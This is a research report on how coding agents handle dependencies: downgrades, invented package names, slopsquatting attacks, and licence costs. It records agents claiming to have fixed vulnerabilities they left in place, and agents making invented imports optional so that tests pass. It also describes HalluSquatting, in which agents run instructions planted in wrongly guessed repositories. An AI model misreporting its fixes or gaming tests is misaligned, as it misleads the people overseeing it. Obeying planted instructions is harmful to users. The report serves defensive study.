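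Downgrading can even be part of a systematic procedure. *PCREQ* (2025) presents a program, not an agent, that searches for compatible versions when a developer upgrades a Python library. If the upgrade conflicts with another package, the program first tries newer versions of that package. If none works, it tries older ones, starting with the most recent to keep the downgrade small. An agent that writes `<2` after the first error skips the search for a newer version that works.

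### How often agents downgrade

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether models can repair projects after a dependency update, but none appears to give a separate rate for downgrades. Most of them don't allow downgrading. *Byam*'s (2025) prompt lets the model change only the project's own code. In *RepoRescue* (2026), agents must adapt old projects to current software by changing only source code.

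BBCBench also forbids agents to downgrade, remove or replace the upgraded library, and a version check rejects any run that does. It groups these violations with syntax errors. This category accounts for 5.3% of failed runs with qwen3-coder and 1.7% with GLM-4.5-Air, but it includes only runs in which the agent had identified the function that changed. An agent that downgraded the library without knowing the cause would be in a different category, so the total share of failed runs with violations could be higher than these figures.

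*Update from Hell* comes closer to an answer. Its agents start from the old version and must carry out the upgrade themselves, and a repair that keeps the old version can't pass. Luo, He and colleagues had language models label all 1,262 failed runs, and 154 were labeled "no upgrade attempted" (12.2% of failed runs and 7.6% of all 2,030 runs). The label covers runs that kept the old dependency and runs that made no effective upgrade for any other reason, so deliberate downgrades are probably rarer.

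The harness made a large difference. OpenCode accounts for 113 of the 154 runs, 70 of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Claude Code accounts for ten across three models. The two labeling models agreed only moderately before a third resolved their disagreements, so small differences between configurations mean little.

Agents stay on old versions more often when they have to find a safe version themselves. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 307 upgrades that remove known vulnerabilities from real projects. An attempt passed if the packages installed, the project built, every test that had passed before still passed, and a new scan showed the vulnerabilities were gone. Without a vulnerability scanner, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 59.6% of the tasks. In 107 of its 124 failures, the vulnerability was still there, and in 70 cases the agent claimed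 to have fixed it.

The researchers call this avoidance, meaning that the agent leaves the vulnerability in place instead of risking the upgrade. In some cases the agent may not have known which version was safe. It failed 20 of the 144 tasks that needed only the recommended version, and in 15 of those failures it had picked a version the scanner still flagged. When Claude Code received the scan results and the recommended upgrade, failures that left a vulnerability in place fell from 107 to 48. Those 48 are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. With this help, its pass rate was 88% for upgrades within the same major version but only 61% for major upgrades, where the risk of breaking the project is greatest.

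Ordinary tests would have missed most of this, because all three agents in the study succeeded in about 93% of cases when judged only by whether the packages installed, the project built and the tests passed. The results need some caution, because the researchers work for Snyk, a security company that sells one of the other two agent setups they tested, and Snyk's own scanner decided which vulnerabilities remained. The researchers also didn't separate agents that moved to an older version from those that kept the same version or upgraded too little, so the number of downgrades among the 107 failures is unknown.

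## Importing packages that do not exist

Coding agents often write package names from memory, as they do version numbers, and sometimes name a package that does not exist in the registry. Researchers call this package hallucination. Some definitions are wider. *PackMonitor* (2026), for example, also counts names from the wrong ecosystem, such as an npm package in a Python project. An invented package is an unrequested change even if the user let the agent choose the packages, because nobody wants a dependency that can't be installed.

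### How a model arrives at a plausible name

A language model writes a package name in small pieces, each likely to follow the text so far. The name isn't checked against real packages unless the harness looks it up or, as in *PackMonitor*, a program limits the model's choices as it writes. For a common package such as NumPy, the likely name is also the correct one. For a less common task, the model may produce a name that follows the usual patterns but nobody has published.

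A model can invent a package name by blending parts of real names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) quotes an answer in which Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` for drawing a database diagram. The part before the slash is an npm scope, a prefix that belongs to one publisher. The dbml scope exists and holds other packages, and the rest of the name describes the task, but the package does not exist.

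A model can also invent a package name by following a naming convention. OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software, names many of its Python add-ons after the framework they monitor, as in `opentelemetry-instrumentation-flask`. *Slopsquatting*, a June 2025 report by Park for the security company Trend Micro, describes a test in which Claude Code followed this pattern for the Litestar framework and listed `opentelemetry-instrumentation-litestar`, which Park could not find on PyPI.

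Agents can also get a package's name wrong when its import name differs from its install name. Programmers load the image library OpenCV with `import cv2` but install it as `opencv-python`. An agent that reads "No module named 'cv2'" and runs `pip install cv2` is using the wrong name.

Some invented names come from other programming languages. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) compared 76,489 invented Python names with the registries of nine other languages or platforms. It found 8.7% of them on npm and 0.8% in the other eight registries combined.

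Most invented package names do not appear to be simple misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues counted how many single-character insertions, deletions or replacements it would take to turn each invented name into the nearest real one. One or two changes were enough for 13.4% of the names, while 48.6% needed six or more. Only 0.17% of the names belonged to real packages that had since been deleted.

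All these explanations are based on the package names, not on what happens inside the model, and Spracklen and colleagues still list the underlying causes as an open question. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't seem to be the cause. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B was asked for packages to work with a weather centre's tools and listed two real packages and two invented ones. Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, and three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. A model can therefore often recognize an invented name when asked, even one it wrote itself.

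### Invented packages, wrong packages and missing functions

Two other errors look much like an invented package in the code but have different consequences. In the invoice project, the three could look like this:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The package does not exist | `import invoicetables`, an invented name | pip finds nothing to install |
| The name belongs to another package | `pip install tabula`, although the code needs tabula-py | The installation succeeds but brings in the wrong package |
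| The package lacks the function | `pdfplumber.read_invoice(path)` | The import succeeds and the call stops with an `AttributeError` |

The library tabula-py reads tables from PDF files, so an agent could reasonably consider it for invoices. Its import line is `import tabula`, so the agent could easily run `pip install tabula` by mistake. This error is harder to notice than an invented name because the install succeeds. By the time a test fails, the wrong package is on the machine and may already have run code.

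*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) suggests that real but wrong packages are about as common as invented ones. Raj and Sahu had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write code for 300 prompts and passed its failures to a larger Llama model. A program flagged 179 package names as hallucinated, but half of them existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

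The true share is probably lower, because the program took names from import lines as well as install commands. Of the 90 flagged names that existed, 52 were `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `camelot` or `skimage`, which match the import names of Pillow, faiss-cpu, tabula-py, camelot-py and scikit-image. The line `from PIL import Image` is correct in a project that installs Pillow, and only `pip install pil` would be a mistake. Raj and Sahu don't report how many of the flags came from install commands.

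Calling a function that doesn't exist in a real package breaks the program, but an attacker can't exploit the error by registering the package's name, because the package already has an owner. Many of the faulty LangChain imports that Majdoub and colleagues counted are errors of this kind. Studies of package hallucination generally exclude them.

### The first large measurement

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and several versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. They prompted the models with programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that a language model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples.

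The researchers collected package names in three ways. They looked for install commands in the output, but only 7% of it contained any. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages it needed, then asked which packages the original task needed. This produced 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were not in the registries. Those missing packages had 205,474 different names.

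The 19.7% figure depends heavily on which models were tested. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of their package references on average, compared with 21.7% for the 13 open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten repetitions for 43% of the prompts and never appeared again for 39%. Many invented names therefore recur consistently when the same prompt is repeated, which helps an attacker predict them.

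For the same reason, making a model less random doesn't remove the problem. High temperature settings, which make a model pick less likely continuations more often, produced many more invented names. But limiting the models to the most likely continuations did not lower the rate, apparently because the invented name is the most likely continuation for some tasks.

Later studies extended this work to other languages, such as Rust in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026). Smaller open models still have high package hallucination rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The rate was 39.2% for the smaller DeepSeek model and 20.9% for the larger one, 38.2% and 18.4% for Gemma, and 47.9% and 27.6% for Qwen.

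### Five models from 2025 and 2026

Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, and collected 199,840 answers. The November 2026 version of the paper reports a mention rate, which is the share of all package references that are invented, and a generation rate, which is the share of answers that contain at least one invented reference.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers that together contain 80 package references, and three of those references, spread over two answers, are invented. The mention rate is 3/80, or 3.75%, and the generation rate is 2/100, or 2%. The mention rate measures how reliable a suggested name is, while the generation rate is closer to how often a user would run into the problem.

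| Model | Mention rate | Generation rate | Mention rate, Python | Mention rate, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst mention rate and the best generation rate. Its generation rate is the best mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Among the answers with code, about 3.1% contained an invented package, which would put the model in the middle of the group.

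The rates also depend on the prompts. Across the five models, the mention rate was 2.28% to 3.10% for the two sets of Stack Overflow questions and 4.79% to 5.44% for the two sets of tasks written by a language model. Neither kind of prompt was sampled from what people ask coding agents today.

### Why the corrected rates are a fifth lower

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave mention rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. Churilov had compared the names with package lists that predated the experiment, so a package published in the meantime looked invented.

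For the new version, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate in the live registries in November 2026, using two methods per registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups found nothing. If the package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer to distinguish packages that already existed from names that the model had invented and somebody had registered later.

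Churilov's corrections reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented references from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were valid import names of real packages, such as `cv2`. Another 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a package name. The status of 11 remained unknown, and one was a spelling variant of a real package.

The corrected count still has errors in both directions. Churilov recognized import names using a table of about 1,157 common ones, so some correct but rare imports still count as inventions. The count also misses some inventions, because the program read only the first package in each `pip install` command and ignored requirements files and installers such as uv. The prompts have been public since January 2025, and if the newer models trained on them, those models could have lower invention rates on these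 prompts than on new ones.

### Have models improved since 2024?

The new rates are between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average of the commercial models from 2024. Churilov infers from this that the best models have hardly improved and that open models have caught up with them. The second conclusion is based on a single open model, DeepSeek V3.2, and doesn't apply to the smaller open models with rates of 18% to 48%.

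Even for the best models, the two studies' rates are less directly comparable than they seem because the studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues rejected import lines as a source and got most of their names by asking the models. Churilov took names from import lines and install commands in the code. A model may well name different packages when asked to list them than when writing a program, so the two studies could have found similar rates by coincidence.

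This difference could also help explain why the two studies disagree about which language is worse. Spracklen and colleagues found a higher rate of invented packages in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), but all five models Churilov tested did worse in Python. The name in a JavaScript import line is normally the package's name on npm, whereas the name in a Python import line often differs from the one on PyPI, so checking import lines tends to inflate the Python rate.

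Unrecognized import names probably don't account for the whole gap of 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points. Going by Churilov's counts, removing the known import names lowered the Python rates by about one point, so removing an equal number of unrecognized ones would still leave Python with the higher rate. Churilov suggests that Python's less uniform naming gives models more ways to build a wrong name, which is plausible but untested.

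### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 2,282 different invented package names, including 104 that all five models produced (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). These 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. Much of the problem therefore comes from a small set of names that users can encounter with any of the five models.

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the models they tested. The two findings are compatible because most distinct names are rare and a few common ones account for many of the references.

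Churilov proposes two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. Their training data overlaps, and many tutorials refer to a package by its import name or an informal name. Models may also extend the same conventions. For example, programmers who use the web framework Ember write imports such as `@ember/service`, and models turn these into install commands. Ember delivers those modules inside its main package, so there is nothing to install under those names.

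Of the 104 names, 54 differ from a registered package by a single character. These may be misspellings, but a short invented name can also easily resemble a real one by chance, because PyPI and npm together hold about five million names.

Outsiders can't register the four Ember names because the Ember organization owns their scope. Anyone may be able to register many of the others, and people have registered a few invented names since the experiment.

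### When the model can run its own code

The studies by Spracklen et al. and Churilov examined what models write without letting them run their code, which a coding agent can usually do. Suppose the agent on the invoice task writes `import invoicetables`. The test fails, and so does `pip install invoicetables`. These failures suggest that the package doesn't exist, and the agent can return to pdfplumber.

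*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes the same point about invented functions and contrasts them with cheating on tests. An agent that writes a fake package gets a passing test in return, but it gains nothing by calling something that doesn't exist, and a check that runs the code catches that mistake at once.

So an invented name tends to correct itself as long as nobody has registered it. If somebody has, the same command succeeds and the agent receives no warning. The correction can also fail for other reasons. Without network access, real packages fail to install too. The tests may never reach the line with the import. Or the agent may have made the import optional:

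```python
try:
    import invoicetables
except ImportError:
    invoicetables = None
```

With this code, the program starts and the tests can pass through another code path, but the invented name stays in the project. A later developer or agent may see it and try to install the package.

An agent that sees the error may still fix it badly. It could guess another name, or write its own package called `invoicetables`, as Matter's agents did with real packages they couldn't obtain.

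In Raj and Sahu's experiment, 114 of the 300 first answers contained a flagged package or otherwise needed a retry. A second attempt by the same model fixed 28 of them. A larger model then retried 85 of the remaining 86 and fixed 14.

An agent would probably do better, because Raj and Sahu's system doesn't appear to have told the model which name was wrong. It mainly raised the temperature for the retry, which Spracklen and colleagues found makes models invent more packages. Some of the flagged names were also correct imports that didn't need changing. After the retry, the first model's failure rate ranged from 0% on ordinary data-processing tasks to 73.3% on prompts designed as bait.

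An agent can also pick up an invented package name from text it reads. The security company Aikido describes one such name that had spread to 237 repositories through instruction files for agents, and agents apparently kept trying to run the package. So a model that rarely invents package names can still install a package that another model invented.

### Measurements on agents

In 2025, Park made one of the first comparisons of how often models and agents invent package names. A language model wrote 100 web-development tasks that called for several libraries less than a year old, and eleven models attempted them. Park then took the ten tasks with the most invented names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the code editor Cursor, which had extra tools for looking up documentation and searching the web. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models alone,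 and Cursor invented the fewest.

Part of this reduction may be due to how the tasks were selected. Park chose tasks on which the models had done especially badly, and results on such tasks tend to look better in a new round even if nothing has improved. Some agents also used different models from those in the first round.

A bigger problem is that many of the tasks required libraries that don't seem to exist. One task required "the latest PyWebSocketX" and "the latest VulcanMind inference library", and Park counted both as the agent's hallucinations. In the five tasks printed in the report's appendix, the agents listed 11 packages that Park couldn't find, eight of which were in the prompts.

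*Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this induced hallucination, and uses natural hallucination for cases where the model makes up the name unprompted. The agents still should have told the user that they could not find the library. But Park's result mostly shows how agents handle a false request, and it doesn't measure how often they import nonexistent packages in ordinary work.

*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents run an install command for a package that doesn't exist. With an ordinary instruction file, the rate was 3.33% in Claude Code, 1.05% in OpenCode and 1.11% in OpenHands, another agent harness. These figures are in the same range as Churilov's generation rates. However, the experiment apparently used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models most Claude Code users have today.

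Sharma and colleagues tested recent models, and their tool blocks package names that are missing from the registry, but their evaluation counts outdated versions, not invented packages. Their tasks would also be a poor test of invention because they involve popular packages, whose names a model is likely to know. The install commands that the agents mostly used for Python and JavaScript would have failed on any unregistered name.

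No one appears to have published a rate of invented packages for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all of which are newer than the models Churilov tested. They may have lower rates, but better coding ability alone doesn't guarantee that. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much newer than GPT-4 Turbo, and its mention rate is practically the same.

A study of these models as agents would have to record more than the finished code. An agent may write an invented package name, try to install it, and remove it after the error. The final code is clean, but the attempt would have been dangerous if an attacker had registered the name. Researchers would therefore need separate counts of how often agents write an invented name, try to install it, and leave it in the project.

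## Slopsquatting: attackers who register the invented names

An agent that tries to install an invented package normally gets an error. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package under a name that language models tend to invent, so the install command succeeds and installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word, according to a note in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It combines "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made content, with "typosquatting", an older attack.

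The attacker uploads a harmful package under a name that a model has invented, then waits for a model to write that name in an answer or a program and for a developer or agent to install the package. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or break into anything. Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can upload to PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first uploads. Because packages can run code during installation, the attacker may have the victim's passwords and access tokens before any tests run.

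### How it differs from typosquatting and dependency confusion

Typosquatting exploits typing errors. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* gives the example of `crossenv`, which an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people who meant `cross-env`. npm now rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. This rule is less useful against slopsquatting, because many invented names don't closely resemble any single real package. It may still block some of the names attackers would most want, since about half of the names invented by all five of Churilov's models are nearly identical to a registered name.

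Dependency confusion exploits the names of private packages. Suppose the invoice company keeps a private package on an internal server, and an attacker learns the package's name and registers it on PyPI. A badly configured installer may then fetch the public package instead of the private one, even though the developer wrote the correct name. The security researcher Alex Birsan made this attack widely known in 2021.

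Slopsquatting relies on a package name that the model invented, so it can work even when nobody mistypes a name and the installer is configured correctly. Once installed, the harmful package can do the same damage as one that got in through a typo or a misconfigured installer. It can be impossible to tell from a package's name alone which of these mistakes its publisher was counting on.

### What the attack depends on

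Slopsquatting does harm only if all of the following are true:

1. Models invent the same names repeatedly.
2. Outsiders can register those names.
3. Agents or people install the packages without checking them.
4. The harm occurs before the registry removes the package.

There is good evidence that models repeat the package names they invent. The Czech trade article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* (Root.cz) reports that when Spracklen and colleagues reran their prompts ten times, the invented name came back at least twice for 58% of them.

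However, an attacker needs names that recur when different people enter different prompts. Churilov's data are more useful here, because each model answered almost 40,000 different prompts. An invented name appeared only 2.8 times on average across all the answers, but the 104 names that all five models invented appeared an average of 26 times each. Most invented names would therefore be of almost no use to an attacker, but a few would be quite useful. Models were already inventing the same names in 2024, when Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, counted 215 names that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and a model by the company Cohere had all invented.

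Outsiders can register only some of these names. Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier version of the shared list, which had more than 100 PyPI names on it. The team replied that its rules left 41 of them open to registration. On npm, outsiders could register 12 of the 16 names on the current list. Lanyado found many invented names for Go and .NET but noted that attackers could not use a large number of them. Go packages are stored at web addresses, and many of the invented addresses belonged to an existing user or domain. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as Microsoft and Google for their owners.

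It is less clear how often agents install such packages without checking them. Hsu and colleagues counted attempts to install nonexistent packages, but apparently used a model from 2024. A more recent case shows that an agent can install a package with little checking. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes researchers who registered an unclaimed package name. Within an hour, a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server. But the agent found the name in documentation that a website publishes for AI agents, so this isn't evidence that a model invented it.

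A person who checks packages before installing them can stop the attack. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, recounts how an engineer at the software firm Softjourn almost installed a malicious package that an agent had suggested. The firm requires its staff to check every package an AI recommends, and the engineer noticed that the source code was a few days old and had hardly any downloads. The account is second-hand and appears to be unconfirmed. An agent allowed to install packages without asking lacks this safeguard unless its harness includes one.

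A malicious package can easily cause harm before it is removed, because installation scripts run within seconds. Removal then protects only later users, and it can be slow. In August 2025, npm removed the first 21 packages of a campaign that Koi Security later named PhantomRaven. The operator uploaded about 80 more over the next two months, and they were still available when Koi discovered the campaign in October.

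### How often people register invented names

Churilov also checked what became of the 2,282 invented names after the models had written them. By 7 November 2026, about six months after the experiment, people had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. The packages were of several kinds:

- 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect.
- One contained malware, and npm removed it.
- One was an empty package whose publisher described it as a reservation of the name.
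- One contained only a manifest, with no code.

The 22 uninspected packages may be malicious, harmless or a mixture. Churilov doesn't infer anyone's intent, since researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them. Some publishers may have wanted a sensible name for a new project. Churilov didn't compare the invented names with equally plausible names that models don't invent, so it isn't known whether 1.1% is unusually high.

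The study also accidentally tested whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket in confidence. The next day, Churilov mistakenly put the same list in a public repository, where it stayed until November. This allowed a comparison of the 104 published names with similar ones that had remained private.

For the main comparison, Churilov chose names that exactly four of the five models had invented and matched the published and unpublished groups by frequency and length. People registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points. Across all the names, the registration rate was about 1% in both groups (one of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones).

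Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but this doesn't prove that lists of invented names are safe to publish. Churilov calculates that, with groups of this size, a rise from 1% could be detected reliably only if it reached about 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. A list that circulated among attackers could have a much larger effect.

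Models also suggest names that attackers have used before. Churilov found at least 23 such names, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, that had belonged to malware the registries later removed. They aren't among the 2,282, because they had belonged to packages before the models wrote them. npm has put its own placeholders under the 13 names, so attackers can't register them for now. The earlier attackers weren't necessarily slopsquatting. They may have chosen the names because they resembled those of real packages, and the models may have picked them up from old text.

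Registering invented names could also interfere with efforts to stop models from producing them. One training method reduces package hallucination by using the registry to sort names into real and invented ones. Once somebody registers an invented name, the method treats it as real and doesn't correct it. This should be uncommon, since about 1% of invented names were registered in six months.

### From huggingface-cli to unused-imports

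Proving that a slopsquatting attack succeeded requires evidence that models invented the name before anyone registered it, that the package did harm, and that a victim installed it. The one malicious package in Churilov's count comes closest. A model had written its name before the package was on npm, but there is no record of anyone installing it. The better-known cases either are harmless tests or have an uncertain connection to invented names.

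Lanyado noticed that models often recommended `pip install huggingface-cli`, but the command-line tool for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, comes in a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package as `huggingface-cli` to see who would install it, and a second one under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. In March 2024, Lanyado reported more than 30,000 genuine downloads of `huggingface-cli` in three months. The installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba project, also contained the wrong command, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

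The test harmed nobody and showed that a package under such a name can reach many machines, but it did not show how many of the downloads resulted from a model's advice. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news summary, puts the downloads at only 15,000 and notes that it is unclear whether generated code was responsible. The tool is called `huggingface-cli`, so a person could easily guess the wrong package name without a model's help. Others may have copied the command from Alibaba's instructions.

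**PhantomRaven.** Koi found 126 npm packages, apparently from a single operator, with more than 86,000 downloads. Each package contained only a script that printed "Hello, world!", but its manifest listed a dependency by web address. During installation, npm fetched that dependency from the operator's server and automatically ran its installation script, which sent the operator email addresses, details of the machine and information about the company's software build systems. Each package's npm page showed no dependencies, and scanners that examined only the registry found nothing suspicious.

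The campaign continued after Koi exposed it. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) describes another 88 packages that the operator published between November 2025 and February 2026. In March, 81 of them were still on npm.

Koi wrote that the packages were stealing passwords and access tokens, but Misal and Raj of the security company Endor Labs found no sign that any secrets had left the victims' machines. Their finding probably applies to the first packages too, because the collecting code they compared was identical across the campaign except for the two lines with the server's address. The operator told Misal and Raj the data was meant to show companies their weaknesses and support claims for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws.

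Misal and Raj still had good reasons to classify the packages as malware. The packages took more data than such a test requires and never mentioned research. The operator used more than 50 throwaway accounts and could change the code on the server at any time. Even if the operator was telling the truth, people who installed the packages were victims of unwanted data collection.

The connection to slopsquatting is weaker, because Koi inferred it from the form of the names. For example, `unused-imports` drops the prefix from the name of a real package, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. A model could well shorten the name this way, but Koi doesn't report testing whether any model did. Koi also writes, without giving evidence, that some victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation.

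A person could make the same mistake. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, has long let users leave out the prefix in its configuration files, and someone might copy the short name from there into an install command. Misal and Raj say some of the later names were a bet that developers would forget the part before the slash. Other names imitate a company's private packages, which is closer to dependency confusion. The PhantomRaven campaign targeted real users, but the idea that it used AI-invented names is only a plausible guess.

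The connection to a model is much stronger for **react-codeshift**. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traced the name to a single commit (a saved set of changes) from 17 October 2025. The commit added 47 agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A language model wrote all of them. At least two told agents to run `react-codeshift`, a name that blends those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. About 100 people copied the whole repository. One user put the file in more than 30 of their own projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese.

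Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026 with a harmless placeholder. By then the name was in 237 repositories. The placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. According to Eriksen, a new package that nobody uses gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from scanners and mirrors (automatic copies of the registry), and none after that. Eriksen therefore attributes the later downloads to agents that followed the skill. This is plausible, but there were only 12 later downloads, and some may have come from people who ran the command themselves or were curious about the package.

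The case also shows that a name can spread even if a model invents it only once, because every agent that loads the file gets the name from the instructions.

PhantomRaven's 126 packages would get 7,600 to 12,600 downloads without any victims if each received Eriksen's baseline of 60 to 100 automatic downloads. That is at most 15% of their 86,000 downloads, although the share could be higher because scanners may also download each new version.

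The PhantomRaven package `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, according to Durnas, who also writes for Aikido. npm has put the name under a security hold. If the hold was already in force in February, those users received a harmless placeholder. Durnas suggests that models may still have been recommending the package, other packages may have depended on it, or people may have found it in old instructions. Durnas suspects slopsquatting but admits that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names".

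Koi, Endor Labs and Aikido sell products that detect harmful packages, so they have an interest in making the threat look large. This is a reason to separate their observations, such as the files and the download counts, from their interpretation of the attackers' plans.

### Invented repositories and agent skills

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, extended the attack from packages to code repositories and agent skills, and called it HalluSquatting. A project's GitHub address includes its owner's name, which users seldom remember. If a user asks an agent to download a project by its name alone, the model may fill in the wrong owner. For recently popular repositories, the six models tested did so 92% of the time, far above the rates for invented packages. The owner's name is hard to guess because it often has nothing to do with the project, and a new project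 may not be in the training data.

An attacker who registers the wrong address controls what the agent finds there. The attacker can put instructions in the repository's files, and the agent may treat them as part of its task and run the commands they contain. This differs from ordinary slopsquatting, in which the package's own code does the damage.

Spira and colleagues tested such an attack from beginning to end. They gave coding agents 20 attempts in each configuration, and the agents carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of them. Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched the wrong repository in seven attempts and carried out the instructions in five of those. Windsurf, another code editor with a built-in agent, fetched it in all 20 attempts and carried out the instructions in 13. Spira and colleagues also asked general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw to install skills, and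 these carried out the instructions in 40% to 100% of ten attempts each.

These were researchers' demonstrations, and no outside victims are known. Spira and colleagues informed the affected companies before publication and left out details that an attacker could copy. The attack on coding agents used one recently popular repository as its main case, so the rates don't apply to projects in general. Only some of the wrong addresses were available to register, and an agent that looks up the repository before downloading it can find the right owner.

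### A rough estimate of the risk

Churilov's figures allow a rough calculation of how often a package name from a model leads to slopsquatting malware. About 4% of the package references were invented, people registered 1.1% of the invented names within six months, and one in 25 of the registered packages was known to be malicious:

0.04 × 0.011 × 1/25 ≈ 0.000018

This is about 1.8 in every 100,000 references. If a company's agents wrote 10,000 package references a month and installed every one, they would install such a package about once every six months.

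The estimate could be far too low or far too high. The one-in-25 figure comes from a single malicious package, and Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others. If all 22 were malicious, the estimate would rise to about 40 in 100,000.

The calculation also treats every invented name as equally likely to attract an attacker, but attackers have good reason to choose the names that models invent most often. Churilov's counts and rates imply that the five models made roughly 144,000 package references. An average name from the shared list accounts for 26 of these, or 18 in 100,000, so a single malicious package under such a name would raise the risk to ten times the estimate. Attackers don't seem to have done this with Churilov's list so far, since the only shared name that anyone registered belongs to the package without code.

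However, many references never lead to an installation. Some are only import lines, and a developer may read an answer without using it. The registrations were also spread over several months, so for much of that time an agent that tried one of the 25 names would have got an ordinary error. The dangerous period is even shorter when a registry removes a malicious package quickly.

The estimate leaves out names that spread through copied instructions, as `react-codeshift` did. It also leaves out malicious packages already in the registry when the models wrote their names, because Churilov counted those as existing packages.

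A low probability per reference may still be worth guarding against, because the damage depends on where the package is installed. An attacker may gain very little from a test machine that holds no passwords, but could use an npm publishing token stored on a company's server to send harmful updates to everyone who installs that company's packages.

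## Licence, maintenance and supply-chain costs that tests do not show

A project can pass all its tests with a malicious package installed. It can also pass them with a package whose licence the company can't comply with, or whose maintainers have stopped working on it. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. If a suite has inputs x₁ to xₙ and expected outputs y₁ to yₙ, a program P passes when

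P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n

This condition covers only the outputs of P, so it leaves out the licence, the maintainer's honesty and future repair work. Two versions of the invoice service can meet it equally well and still differ in all three, and adding more invoices to the test suite won't reveal the difference.

Tests also miss some of what a program does while it runs. The invoice test checks only the total that `extract_total()` returns. If a library returned the right table and also sent the server's passwords to a stranger, the test would still pass.

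### Permissive and copyleft licences

Copyright covers most published code, so a company needs the owner's permission to use it. A licence gives that permission on certain conditions. Permissive licences, such as the MIT and BSD licences, let anyone use the code in a closed-source product as long as they keep the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence, requires anyone who distributes a program based on the code to offer the program's source code on the same terms.

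The Lesser GPL (LGPL) lets closed-source programs use a library but requires modified versions of the library to stay under the LGPL. The Affero GPL (AGPL) extends the GPL's duty to share source code to software that people use over a network without receiving a copy.

The licences of transitive dependencies also matter. For example, an agent might add a hypothetical MIT-licensed package, `invoicekit`, that needs an AGPL library to read PDFs. The manifest lists only the MIT package, but the service also runs the AGPL code.

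Python's developers have run into this problem with chardet, a library that guesses a text's character encoding. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, reports that its LGPL licence kept both chardet and some modules that depended on it out of the Python standard library.

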